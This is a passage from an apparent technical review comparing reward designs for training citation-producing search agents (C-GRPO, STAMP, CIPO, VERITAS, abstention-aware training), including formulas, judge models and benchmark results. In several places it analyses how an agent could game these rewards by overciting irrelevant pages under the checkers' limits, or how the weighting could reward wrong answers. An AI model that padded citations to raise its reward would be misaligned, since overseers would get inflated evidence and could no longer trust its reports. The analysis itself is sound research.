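CaRR checks at most 20 cited pages per run and STAMP at most 15, which limits the damage. The C-GRPO agent cited an average of 4.3 pages in the BrowseComp comparison, and an agent citing that many could add ten irrelevant pages without reaching either limit. STAMP also divides the credit for each fact among its supporting documents, so citing five sources for the same fact earns no more in total than citing one. But it doesn't penalise a citation that supports nothing.

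The abstention-aware method does. A judge model compares the cited passages with a list of the facts needed to answer the question and gives two scores. Coverage is the share of those facts that the passages contain. Redundancy is 0 if every citation is useful and rises in steps to 1 if more than about half are repetitive or irrelevant. After standardising each score within a group of attempts, the program calculates

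advantage = 2 × outcome + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy

The penalty is fairly weak. An attempt that is one standard deviation above average on both coverage and redundancy gains 3 for coverage and loses only 1 for redundancy. Once more than half of an agent's citations are useless, adding more doesn't increase the penalty. The penalty also cancels out if the agent overcites equally in every attempt at a question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues did not report a training run without the penalty, so its effect is unknown.

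The weights could also make training reinforce attempts with wrong answers. If such an attempt scores one standard deviation below average for its answer and one above for coverage, its advantage is positive (−2 + 3 = 1). Rewarding evidence in wrong answers badly damaged training in the C-GRPO experiments, although the two methods combine their rewards differently.

SelfCite addressed overlong citations by equalising their length in each training pair, but this is harder to do when agents choose their own searches and citations.

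### How the methods compare

| Method | What earns the reward, besides a correct answer | Who judges the evidence | Extra training cost | Independent test of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPO | Reasoning and queries that depend on the latest result | The agent's own probabilities | One more scoring pass, adding 5–9% to each step | Partial: GPT-5.5 read the runs |
| C-GRPO | Cited facts that connect to the answer | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Splitting each question into facts, then judging each run | None |
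| STAMP | Searches that first turned up a supporting document | GPT-5.1 | An evidence graph for each question, then judging each run | None |
| VERITAS | Reasoning that reflects the results, and an answer that appears in the reasoning | A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model and a text match | Labelling 27,000 examples and training the judge | None: the reward model also scored the trained agents |
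| Abstention-aware training | Abstaining on hard questions, and citing the necessary facts without padding | gpt-oss-120b | Estimating success rates in advance, then judging each run | None |

The judges appear accurate on the training tasks. People agreed with CaRR's judge on 95.1% of 164 facts, and with STAMP's on 96% to 97% of decisions in a sample of 200 runs. Their task is easier than general citation checking because they look for specific facts from the question. They also assess only whether the evidence supports those facts, not whether the model used it. CIPO's score comes closest to measuring use, but it covers only reasoning and queries, not the words of the final answer.

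The accuracy figures are hard to compare because the methods use different models, questions and search tools. In the one direct comparison, Xu and colleagues trained the same 30-billion-parameter base model with C-GRPO's reward on their own questions. It scored 23.6% across their three benchmarks, slightly below the 24.1% for outcome-only GRPO, and adding STAMP raised it to 26.0%. The training data, tools and judge differed from those in the original C-GRPO work, so this was not an exact replication, but C-GRPO's advantage over an outcome-only reward evidently depends on the setup.
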